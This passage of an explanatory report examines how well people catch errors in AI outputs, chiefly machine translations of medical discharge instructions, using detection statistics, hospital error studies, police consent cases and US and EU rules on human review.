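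Participants who thought they were better at detecting lies than the system tended to depart further from its verdicts, though the correlation was modest (0.34). Loconte and colleagues also point to truth-default theory, Timothy Levine's account of why people presume honesty, and to the social consequences of calling someone a liar. Participants faced no such consequences in the experiment and earned no bonus for accuracy.

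People may respond differently to an algorithm's accusations when they choose to see its verdict. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which some people could request the verdict and others received it automatically. Those who requested it were more likely to follow its accusations. But people who already trust algorithms may be the ones who ask, so this doesn't show that choosing makes people more trusting.

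### What decides which way people lean

The next table gives the share of right outputs that people rejected (under-reliance) and the share of wrong ones that they accepted (over-reliance).

| Experiment | Own answer first? | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code assertions (Kaufman and colleagues) | No | 26% | 51% |
| Reasoning answers (Friedman and colleagues) | No | 19–29% | 46–75% |
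| Top two answers (Xu and colleagues) | No | 23% | 61% |
| Quiz, unsure teams (Gor and colleagues) | Yes | 1% | 9% |
| Quiz, confident teams (Gor and colleagues) | Yes | 17% | 1% |

The quiz rates leave out cases where the team and the AI were both wrong, so they are not fully comparable with the others, but they still show the direction of the gap. People accepted wrong outputs more often than they rejected right ones in every row except the last, which covers teams that were confident in their own answer. Giving an answer first was not enough to remove the gap, since unsure teams had done that too.

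None of these experiments randomly assigned people to answer before or after seeing the AI's answer. Confident teams probably also knew more about the question, so confidence alone may not explain why they resisted wrong advice. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people rated how likely each possible answer was before and after consulting a language model. Their ratings moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, which suggests that they recognised some errors, but they ended up no more accurate than the model alone.

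Someone who can't read a Spanish translation is like an unsure quiz team, because they have no version of their own to compare it with. A bilingual checker could translate a critical phrase, such as a dose, before looking at the machine's version. This might make an error easier to spot, much as a question about a distinguishing fact helped people notice the wrong name in the Moses experiments. But the checker might also change good wording just because it differs from their own, as professional translators often do.

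The lie-detection results suggest that people's judgments also depend on whether accepting the AI's output means carrying on or raising an alarm. People accepted verdicts of "true" more readily than accusations, which simple deference to machines would not explain. They most readily accepted the conclusion that nothing was wrong. For a translation, a piece of code or a chatbot's answer, that conclusion means accepting the AI's work, but for an accusation it means overruling the AI. This would also explain why English speakers often ignored highlights that marked errors in a translation they had already accepted, although those highlights were unreliable enough to justify some doubt.

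How well people judge an output also depends on how easily they can check it. Xu and colleagues read through the questions where advice had helped or hurt, and found that suggestions helped when they pointed to a passage in a long text that people could then check, or were close enough to the right answer to be easy to correct. Suggestions hurt on tedious problems, where people could avoid the work by accepting a wrong answer. This fits the quiz results, since people can check a name against a few clues in seconds.

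People don't always use the best evidence available. Gor and colleagues compared 57 features of the explanations that the AI teammates gave. Quotation marks were the best single predictor of which explanation a team chose, but they only weakly predicted whether the answer was right. GPT-4o also rated whether each explanation showed an understanding of the question, and these ratings predicted correct answers well but the teams' choices poorly. Quotation marks may therefore mislead quiz players the way smooth writing misleads readers of a translation.

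Unlike readers of a translation, programmers can test AI output by running it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 developers, 73.3% said they check AI-written code by running it and looking at the output, and only 25.0% said they read every line beforehand. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The survey can't show how large the gap is in ordinary work, since it doesn't count the good code that developers accepted or rejected. But developers have some chance to learn what they missed when a program eventually fails, while someone who sends a mistranslated message to a neighbour may never hear about the error.

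## How much does human checking help when errors are rare?

If 5% of translations are bad and people who can't read them check them all, about 3.4% of the translations they accept will still be bad. They will also send more than a quarter of the good ones to review. If they are given question-answer tables, 1.9% of the translations they accept will be bad. These figures assume that people flag the same shares of good and bad translations in ordinary use as in the experiment by Ki and colleagues, where half of the translations were bad. That may be too optimistic, because people searching for something, such as weapons in luggage, tend to miss a larger share when it is rare.

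### Why experiments use so many bad translations

Testing people on equal numbers of good and bad translations saves time. Participants in the COVID-19 experiment took a median of 15 minutes to judge twenty translations, ten of them bad. If only 5% had been bad, they would have had to judge 200 translations to see ten bad ones, which would have taken about two and a half hours.

The experiment can measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but not how likely a single verdict is to be correct in ordinary use. Of the translations that unaided participants accepted, 40% were bad, and of those they flagged, 66% were bad. Both figures depend on the share of all translations that are bad. That share was half in the experiment and is probably lower in ordinary use, since few people would keep using a translation app that failed half the time.

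### How often real translations are bad

The most detailed recent figures come from hospital tests of translated discharge instructions, the written advice that patients take home. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions at the University of California, San Francisco. Both systems translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, ChatGPT-4 translated about 89% accurately and Google about 80%, according to *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care. At most 6% of the instruction sets contained an error that could harm a patient, and since each set contains many sentences, most of the inaccurate ones must have been harmless.

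Errors may be more common where they matter most. *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, the San Francisco team's earlier analysis of 50 instruction sets, found that Google was more likely to mistranslate sentences that tell patients when to come back.

A study at Seattle Children's Hospital, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), found much higher error rates. The researchers split 34 sets of discharge instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Professional translators scored Microsoft's machine translations and human ones without knowing which was which. The next table shows how many translated sections contained an error likely to delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

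| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, human | Whole sets, machine | Whole sets, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

One harmful error turned "feeding tube" into "test tube" in an instruction for a parent to check the tube's position. The scoring was strict, though, since by the same standard one in five of the professional translators' Chinese sections also had a serious error.

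Two studies from other hospitals found almost nothing wrong. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 100 real instruction sets. One of the four reviewers objected to the Spanish term for "concussion" in one translation, but it was judged acceptable on a second look. Even with no bad translations in 100, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* reports no harmful errors by ChatGPT-4 in Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese. The contrast with Seattle's 41% for Vietnamese sections suggests that the system and the scoring matter as much as the language.

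None of these studies tested a model from 2026, and newer models probably make fewer errors, so the 5% used below is only an assumption. It may be too high for Spanish with a current model, and it is far too low for Somali with the system that Seattle tested.

### A thousand translations

Suppose people check 1,000 translations, 50 of them bad, and flag good and bad ones at the same rates as in the COVID-19 experiment.

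| | No aid | Question-answer tables |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 721 | 821 |
| Bad ones among them | 25 (3.4%) | 16 (1.9%) |
| Flagged | 279 | 179 |
| Bad ones among them | 25 (9%) | 34 (19%) |

Without an aid, readers miss half of the bad translations, and a bilingual reviewer has to read about 11 flagged translations to find each bad one. Flagging the same number at random would have caught 14 bad translations. With tables, readers catch 34, and the reviewer reads about five flagged translations for each bad one.

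Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge the check because it treats an unnecessary review as being as bad as a missed error. Unaided readers would be right about 72% of the time and those with tables 84%, while accepting everything unread would give 95% accuracy.

The effect of a verdict is easiest to calculate with odds, the chance that a translation is bad divided by the chance that it is good. With *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate,

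odds after acceptance = odds before × (1 − *D*) / (1 − *F*)

odds after a flag = odds before × *D* / *F*.

An unaided reader's acceptance multiplies the odds that a translation is bad by 0.67, and a flag multiplies them by 1.9. With tables, the multipliers are 0.37 and 4.5. If only 1% of translations are bad, about 0.7% of those that unaided readers accept will be bad, as will 1.9% of those they flag, so 98% of their flags will be false alarms.

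A lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications, so it approves 50% more harmful ones than before. The same would happen at a clinic if better software led it to translate three times as many messages but only halved the share of bad translations getting through.

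### Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching images miss targets far more often when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes later studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners, and drivers looking for hazards.

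*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search where targets were rare (in 1% to 30% of images) with one where they were common (in 40% to 60%). When targets were rare, people's criterion (c) was 1.8 standard deviations higher on average, but their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. In some experiments the paper describes, people missed 30% to 40% of targets when they were rare, compared with 10% when they were common. If d′ is unchanged, a rise in misses from 10% to 35% means that c increased by about 0.9. The average shift may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed for the analysis.

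One leading account is that people searching for rare targets need more evidence before reporting one and give up sooner. A reader checking a long run of good translations might similarly start to skim. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of searches and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention. But such lapses should also lower d′, so this explanation fits the combined results less well.

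People also miss a larger share of a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. In *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the Association for Psychological Science describes data from an airport security game. Players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even if 5% of translations are bad, a particular error, such as a missing "not", may be this rare.

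Feedback may determine whether translation users would show the same effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in c when people learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Several experiments without feedback found no shift. In some sorting tasks, the effect reversed, and people began to include borderline items in a category as it became rarer. A translation checker might likewise start to flag harmless synonyms after seeing few real errors. People who send a translation seldom learn whether it was bad, so the usual laboratory results may overstate how many more errors they would miss when errors are rare.

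Asking several people to check each translation may not reduce the number of missed errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. Combining their judgments did not reduce the misses, although it did in most other conditions. A majority vote can increase misses when each checker misses more than half of the errors. For example, if five independent checkers each catch 40% of the bad translations, a majority of them will flag only 32%.

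No published experiment appears to have had people judge the same AI outputs at different error rates. The closest are the face-matching experiments in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, in which people used an AI system's predictions to help decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Some conditions contained few mismatched pairs, and performance dropped steeply whenever the AI was wrong. But these conditions made mismatched pairs rare, not AI errors, so the results don't show how well people check translations when errors are rare.

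The bell-curve model can at least show how much a change in c would matter. The next table repeats the example of 1,000 translations with the same d′ but with c half a point higher or lower than in the COVID-19 experiment.

| Readers | Bad translations accepted | Good translations flagged | Share of accepted translations that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid, more trusting | 34 | 124 | 4.0% |
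| No aid, as in the experiment | 25 | 254 | 3.4% |
| No aid, more suspicious | 15 | 429 | 2.8% |
| Tables, more trusting | 25 | 60 | 2.8% |
| Tables, as in the experiment | 16 | 144 | 1.9% |
| Tables, more suspicious | 8 | 284 | 1.2% |

If rarity made readers more trusting by this amount, readers with tables would miss about as many bad translations as unaided readers would at the experiment's rates. Readers with tables would still be more useful checkers, because they would flag far fewer good translations.

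Rewards can partly offset the effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, though prevalence had a stronger influence than reward. Rewards also become more expensive as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a business-school summary of research, explains that employers must pay people more to stay vigilant when the AI rarely fails. Suppose an employer pays a bonus *b* for each error caught, and checking a translation takes effort worth *e*. With prevalence *p*, the check is worthwhile to the worker only if

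*p* × *D* × *b* > *e*.

At the unaided detection rate, the bonus has to be worth about 4 times the effort of one check when half the translations are bad and 39 times when 5% are. Such a bonus would also reward someone who flagged everything, unless false alarms carried a penalty.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *P* be the chance that a translation is bad, given everything the checker knows. Let *L* be the cost of a missed error and *R* the cost of a review. If a review fixes every error, accepting the translation costs *P* × *L* on average and reviewing it costs *R*. The checker should therefore send it to review when

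*P* × *L* > *R*.

In *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025), which tested AI translation for clinical use, professionally edited AI translations took 7.1 minutes on average, and fully professional translations took 16.8. At 7.1 minutes each, reviewing the 279 translations that unaided readers flagged would take 33 hours, or about 78 minutes for each bad translation found. With tables, it would take 21 hours, or about 37 minutes for each bad translation found. Short sentences would take less time, but the ratio would be similar.

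Human review takes the reviewer's time, and the delay may also harm patients if they have to leave with English instructions before the review is done. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation can take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances but more commonly takes several days.

If reviewers catch only a share *r* of errors, the rule becomes *P* × *r* × *L* > *R*. The professional translators who edited without highlights in the earlier experiment fixed 44% of the planted errors. At that rate, the loss from a missed error would have to be more than twice as large to justify a review as it would if reviewers caught every error.

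The cost rule and the odds above show when a reader's verdict should change what happens to a translation. If an error costs little compared with a review, accepting even flagged translations is cheaper. If an error costs a great deal, even translations the reader accepted should go to review. The verdict matters only between these two limits. The next table gives each limit as the cost of a missed error, measured in reviews, again assuming that reviewers catch every error.

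| Share of translations that are bad | No aid | Question-answer tables |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.2 to 3.7 |
| 5% | 11 to 29 | 5 to 52 |
| 1% | 53 to 149 | 23 to 269 |

When 5% of translations are bad, asking unaided readers for a verdict is useful only if avoiding a missed error is worth between 11 and 29 reviews by a bilingual person. Avoiding a misleading restaurant menu is probably worth fewer than 11 reviews, so it is better to accept every translation. Avoiding a wrong dose is surely worth more than 29, so a bilingual person should review every translation. With tables, readers' verdicts are useful over a much wider range.

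### When is an acceptance bias reasonable?

These limits keep the readers' cut-off where it was in the experiment, but a reader could also adjust it to the stakes. The earlier formula for the best cut-off counted only the cost of mistakes, while the one in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also includes the value of right decisions. In translation, even a correct flag costs a review, so it saves *L* − *R*, while a false alarm wastes *R*. This gives

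β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*R* / (*L* − *R*)].

The best c is still ln(β) / d′, which is zero when *p* × *L* = *R*. An acceptance bias is therefore reasonable if a missed error is less bad than 1/*p* reviews, which is 2 reviews when half of the translations are bad and 20 when 5% are. The participants' c of 0.30 would be ideal if a missed error were as bad as about 1.8 reviews in the experiment, or about 17 at a prevalence of 5%.

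The next table shows the best c when 5% of translations are bad, and the shares of bad and good translations that readers would flag at that c.

| Cost of a missed error | No aid: c | Bad / good flagged | Tables: c | Bad / good flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reviews | 2.4 | 2% / 0.3% | 1.0 | 40% / 4% |
| 20 reviews | 0 | 63% / 37% | 0 | 78% / 22% |
| 100 reviews | −2.6 | over 99% / 99% | −1.1 | 97% / 63% |

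Unaided readers have so little evidence that their best policy quickly becomes accepting or flagging almost everything. If a missed error counts as much as 100 reviews, readers with tables could still accept more than a third of the good translations while catching 97% of the bad ones.

Habitually accepting Spanish translations of everyday messages may therefore be reasonable, but doing the same for Somali would be a mistake if most translations are bad, as they were in Seattle. It would also be a mistake for instructions about when to return to hospital, if errors are more common and more harmful there than in the rest of the text.

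The person who decides may also weigh the costs differently from the person who receives the translation. An English speaker who asks for a review has to find a bilingual person and wait, while the neighbour suffers the consequences of a missed error. A sender who counts only their own costs will accept too many translations, even if they judge the risk correctly. (Where the law requires human review, as US rules do for some medical documents, the sender's own weighing of costs no longer decides.)

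### From sentences to documents

People usually send whole documents, so even a low error rate per sentence can leave many documents with an error. If 5% of sentences are bad and errors occur independently, 64% of 20-sentence documents will contain at least one bad sentence. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower this figure. If errors had been independent in the Seattle study, about 26% of the Spanish instruction sets and 96% of the Chinese ones would have contained a serious error. Martos and colleagues found 24% and 88%.

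False alarms add up too, as in the earlier example of ten-sentence texts. If unaided readers judged each sentence separately and flagged the document whenever they flagged a sentence, the chance that an error-free document of 20 sentences would pass is

0.733²⁰ ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2%. With question-answer tables, it would be 0.848²⁰, or about 3.7%. For a document with one bad sentence, the unaided figure is about 0.1%, so readers would flag virtually every document, whether or not it contained an error.

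Actual judgments are not independent. A trusting reader might accept all twenty sentences and a wary one might flag several, so more error-free documents would pass than calculated here. Readers would also soon flag less if nearly every document went to review.

But if readers became more trusting, they would lose most of their ability to catch errors. For 90% of error-free 20-sentence documents to pass, readers who judge each sentence independently could flag only about 0.5% of good sentences. At the unaided d′ of 0.64, they would then catch about 3% of bad sentences and flag 12% of documents with one bad sentence, compared with 10% of error-free documents. With question-answer tables, they would catch about 15% of bad sentences and flag 23% of documents with one bad sentence.

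## How should AI outputs be checked when a missed error is costly?

If a missed error could seriously harm someone, a qualified person who reads both languages should compare the translation with the source, even if the sender has noticed nothing wrong. US health rules require human review of critical medical text. In many other settings the sender alone decides whether to get a review, and two American police searches show how that can fail.

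### Two traffic stops

In September 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English, and used Google Translate to talk to him. The software translated "Can I search the car?" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?". "Buscar" usually means to look for something, so the trooper had more or less asked whether he could look for the car. Cruz-Zamora said yes, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In June 2018, a federal court ruled that Cruz-Zamora had not clearly consented to a search and suppressed the evidence.

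A Pennsylvania trooper had a similar problem in December 2018. He and Vismani Canales Carmenates, who spoke only Spanish, passed a phone with a translation app back and forth. The app left some long answers untranslated and gave an English translation of another that began "you already see the see a bear". The trooper still used the app to ask for permission to search, although there were professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle. A court suppressed the evidence, and the Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld that decision in December 2021.

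rpstranslations (2026), in *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, recounts both cases. The blog belongs to a professional interpreter, who has an obvious interest in the failures of machines, but the judgments it describes came from courts.

The troopers had different problems. In Kansas, the two men's repeated trouble communicating should have made the trooper cautious, but the translated question looked like reasonable Spanish. Google Translate later turned that Spanish back into "Can I find the car?", so a backtranslation would have exposed the error. The Pennsylvania trooper could see that the English was nonsense, so he needed a rule to stop and use the forms more than he needed help spotting errors. The Israeli police who arrested a man over a mistranslated "good morning" also lacked such a rule, since nobody had to ask an Arabic speaker first.

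Harm in medicine is harder to trace. The hospital studies of discharge instructions counted errors that could hurt a patient but did not count actual injuries. A patient who takes the wrong dose, or an asylum applicant whose statement is garbled, may never learn that the translation was to blame. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how often translations do harm.

### What US health rules require

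The review requirement for medical text appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online collection of federal regulations. Health providers under the rule may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations:

- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care;
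- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Any one of these is enough, and most discharge instructions would probably meet all three. According to AI Standard of Care, an unofficial guide, a qualified translator must be proficient in both languages, know the specialised vocabulary and follow professional ethics. The rule also bars providers from relying on unqualified staff to communicate with patients, so a nurse who only studied Spanish at school could not approve a translation.

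The requirement applies even when nobody suspects an error. In terms of the cost rule, a missed error in critical text is treated as so serious that the sender's opinion of the translation should make no difference. This is sensible, given how little unaided senders can tell about a translation's quality.

The rule is vaguer about the review itself. It doesn't specify whether the translator must compare the two texts line by line, how long this should take or how many errors a competent reviewer should find. It may also be difficult to prove that a review took place. Dynamic Language's *The Machine Translation Guardrail in Section 1557* reports that most organisations could not show from their records which translated texts a human had reviewed. This is a vendor's blog with a commercial reason to make the claim, but a hospital can easily test it on its own records.

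The requirement took effect on 5 July 2024 and was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the gender identity parts of the same rules. HHS, the federal health department, announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national origin discrimination, which are the basis for language rights.

In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced an end to "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes with federal funding. A policy has a disparate impact if its effect is discriminatory, whatever its purpose. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* adds that the change took effect immediately, without a period for public comment. The translation rule states its duty directly, so a patient should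 not need to prove a discriminatory effect to show that a hospital broke the rule. It is unclear whether the department will pursue such cases as readily as before.

### Federal agencies and English

Federal policy has moved away from translating the government's own communications. In March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language and revoked an order from 2000 on access for people with limited English. The new order did not require agencies to stop translating. In July 2025, the Attorney General issued a memo, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Department of Justice, 2025), which encourages agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation". The memo asks agencies to translate mission-critical information accurately but does not mention human review.

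It also asks them to state on each such translation that the English version is authoritative. This may protect an agency in a dispute, but it doesn't help a reader who can't read the English.

The department went further in November 2026, telling agencies in new guidance that they "should strive to operate solely in English" (Political Wire, *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only*, 2026). The guidance is open for comment until 11 January (Williams, *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language*, 2026).

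The order and the 2025 memo bind only federal agencies. National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* says that state and local health departments and other bodies with federal funding keep their existing duties. But these bodies now have less official advice on how to meet them. The Justice Department withdrew its guidance for them in April 2025, and the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own in 2026, according to Dynamic Language's *DHS Rescinded Its Title VI Language Access Guidance*. In its old guidance, the Justice Department had told them to weigh how many people needed language help, how often they needed it, how important the service was and what resources were available.

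Lawyers also disagree about how far Title VI requires language help. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court treated a failure to provide it as possible discrimination by national origin. The Justice Department argues that the court overruled this in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which ruled that individuals can't sue over discriminatory effects. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025) replies that *Sandoval* did not address language access or change the rights that Title VI protects.

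Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14224 "Designating English as the Official Language of the United States"* cites a March 2025 news report that the government had cancelled a translation contract for people phoning Homeland Security about benefits or employment status. Staff were to end calls in languages they did not speak fluently. These callers still need to understand what they are told, so some will probably turn to a free app, and then the only person checking the translation will read just one of the two languages.

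### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, though the Act has no rule specifically for checking translations. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. Overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.

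The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply by August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date. For translation, the Act's scope matters more than its dates. Its introduction gives translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work that may fall outside the high-risk category, even in a sensitive field. An asylum office that machine-translates an applicant's papers before an official assesses the claim might therefore have no duty under Article 14 to oversee the translation.

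Awareness of automation bias would also achieve little alone. It could make an English speaker more suspicious, but it wouldn't teach them Spanish.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what overseers need besides awareness. They derive four conditions from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. The examples in the last column apply these conditions to translation.

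| Condition | What the overseer needs | Who might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to change the system's output or its effects | A reviewer whose corrections arrive after the patient has gone home |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know how to reduce it | A sender who can't read the translation |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | A reviewer too bored to keep concentrating |
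| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk | A reviewer who mainly wants to meet a quota |

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If so, a clinic can't hand responsibility to a receptionist by having her sign off a Somali leaflet that she can't read. Her signature would show that somebody had looked at the leaflet, but she would not be an effective overseer.

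### When oversight exists only on paper

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, gives examples of overseers who lacked one or more of these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The report lists assumptions about oversight that the Supervisor considers too optimistic. One is that people with the formal power to overrule a system can use it. For example, from 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

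Another assumption is that overseers want what the people affected would want. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were responsible for reviewing automated notices demanding that welfare recipients repay money. Management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review. Translators would have a similar reason to hurry if a hospital paid them by the word to check machine output and kept no record of the errors they missed.

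EDPS also describes a study with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

EDPS chose these examples to illustrate failures, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often it does. Sterz and colleagues call the research mixed and cite studies in which operators caught a system's errors. The remedies EDPS proposes are still sound: enough time for each review, training, decent working conditions and protection for staff who overrule the machine. It also suggests that an organisation should presume a system is in effect deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

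EDPS warns against using human oversight to excuse a defective system, and the Seattle results for Somali show why. Machine translation got 92% of the sections seriously wrong, compared with 13% for professional translation. If a reviewer fully repaired 85% of the bad machine sections, about 14% of all sections would still be wrong, roughly the professional rate. If the reviewer repaired only 44%, about 52% would still be wrong. A reviewer would have to rewrite most of the machine output to match the professional rate, so a clinic would do better to ask for a human translation from the start.

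### Which error does each arrangement reduce?

If machine translation is good enough to be worth checking, an organisation can check it in several ways, which don't all reduce the same kind of mistake.

| Arrangement | Missed errors | False alarms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual review of all critical text | Fewer in critical text | Many reviews of good text | Reviewers miss errors too |
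| Routing by suspected error | Fewer where the signal is good | Fewer reviews than checking everything | A missed error never reaches a reviewer |
| Pre-translated phrases | Almost none in the phrases | Almost none | They can't cover free conversation |
| Forced comparison with the source | Fewer | Fewer if the comparison is accurate | It takes time |
| Tests with planted errors | Shows how many people miss | Shows how many people raise | A test alone corrects nothing |

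The first two determine which texts a reviewer sees. A clinic can select sentences for review by their subject or by whether someone suspects an error in them. Suppose it translates 1,000 sentences, of which 200 are critical, such as those about doses and warning signs. If 5% of the sentences in each group are bad, there are 10 bad critical sentences and 40 bad routine ones. Suppose also that reviewers repair 85% of the bad sentences they see, the lower estimate for the European Commission's translators.

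| What goes to review | Sentences reviewed | Critical sentences still bad | Routine sentences still bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What unaided senders flag | 279 | 5.7 | 23 |
| What senders with question-answer tables flag | 179 | 4.2 | 17 |
| All critical text | 200 | 1.5 | 40 |
| All critical text, plus what senders with tables flag in the rest | 343 | 1.5 | 17 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 1.5 | 6 |

Sending all critical text to review costs less than reviewing the sentences that unaided senders suspect are wrong, and it leaves about a quarter as many critical sentences wrong. It also makes better use of senders, who can't judge the Spanish but can tell from the English that a sentence gives a dose. The advantage grows if errors are more common in critical sentences, as one hospital study found for Google's translations of instructions on when to come back.

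Someone still has to decide which messages are critical and which are routine, and a sender in a hurry could get this wrong. For example, an instruction to check a feeding tube's position may look routine. A fixed list of critical topics would help, and so would treating doubtful cases as critical.

These figures depend heavily on the reviewer. At the 44% repair rate of the professionals who faced planted errors, reviewing all critical text would leave 5.6 critical sentences wrong, about as many as unaided senders would leave with the better reviewer. A second reviewer would reduce that to about 3.1, but only by repairing 44% of the errors the first one missed. Most of the corrupted acronyms in that experiment got past every reader who worked without highlights, so a second such reader would not have caught them.

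Software can also choose what people see. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability fixed in advance. If the set has one answer, the system uses it without human input. If it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, this has made people and systems more accurate together. The method suits a choice between a few labels better than translation, where a sentence can have dozens of acceptable versions. The system's confidence is also useful only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong.

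### Phrases that somebody has already checked

An organisation can have recurring messages translated and checked once. A police force, for example, might ask three translators to check a consent form and then use it in 1,000 traffic stops. Because the form is reused so often, the force can check it far more carefully than a trooper could at the roadside, including by testing whether Spanish speakers understand what they are agreeing to.

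Such phrases let the trooper ask a question but don't help with the answer, unless the form offers a few choices for the other person to tick. Carmenates gave long answers that no form could have listed in advance, and a conversation like that needs an interpreter.

People also have to use the phrases. The Pennsylvania trooper had his forms within reach but chose the app, perhaps because it was quicker or let him at least attempt a conversation. A police force could remove the choice by accepting consent only on a form or through an interpreter. This would also have prevented the Kansas error, without requiring the trooper there to notice anything wrong with the Spanish.

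### Making reviewers compare the texts

Reviewing a translation can involve very different amounts of work. ASTM (2023), a translation standard, defines "bilingual editing" as comparing the translation with the source to verify that it fully conveys the content, and requires a translator other than the original one to do it. The US health rule requires only a review, so a translator could read the Spanish alone, improve the style and honestly report having reviewed it. Because a translation can read smoothly and still give the wrong dose, an organisation that needs accuracy should explicitly ask for a comparison with the source.

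Revisers tend to look mostly at the translation, so asking them to check the source may not be enough. A clinic could have the reviewer read the translation first and write down each dose, time limit and warning sign, then compare the notes with the source. This resembles a question-answer table in which a qualified person supplies the answers. It would make swapped numbers and missing conditions hard to overlook, though the reviewer could still miss errors elsewhere. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on translations. For a sender who knows only English, the nearest substitutes are backtranslations and question-answer tables, which reduced both kinds of mistake in the COVID-19 experiment.

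### Testing the people who check

An organisation won't know how well its reviewers catch errors unless it gives them errors whose location it already knows. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes such a test, in which software plants errors in an AI's draft after the AI has written it. The designers had first told the AI to include a falsehood, but it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the trick. The planted errors include omissions and unsupported additions, which earlier studies found common in AI-written summaries.

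Candidates must catch the errors and leave the true but surprising statements next to them unchanged. Doing well at one task doesn't make up for failing the other. A serious error in the finished work also limits the candidate's result, however good the rest is. A translation department could apply the same rule, so that correcting ten commas would not make up for missing one wrong dose.

The test records time but does not score it, because someone who forwards the AI's output without reading it will always finish first. Robodebt's managers did the opposite by setting targets for volume.

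A short test proves less than it seems to. If a reviewer catches all *n* planted errors, the highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

*U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

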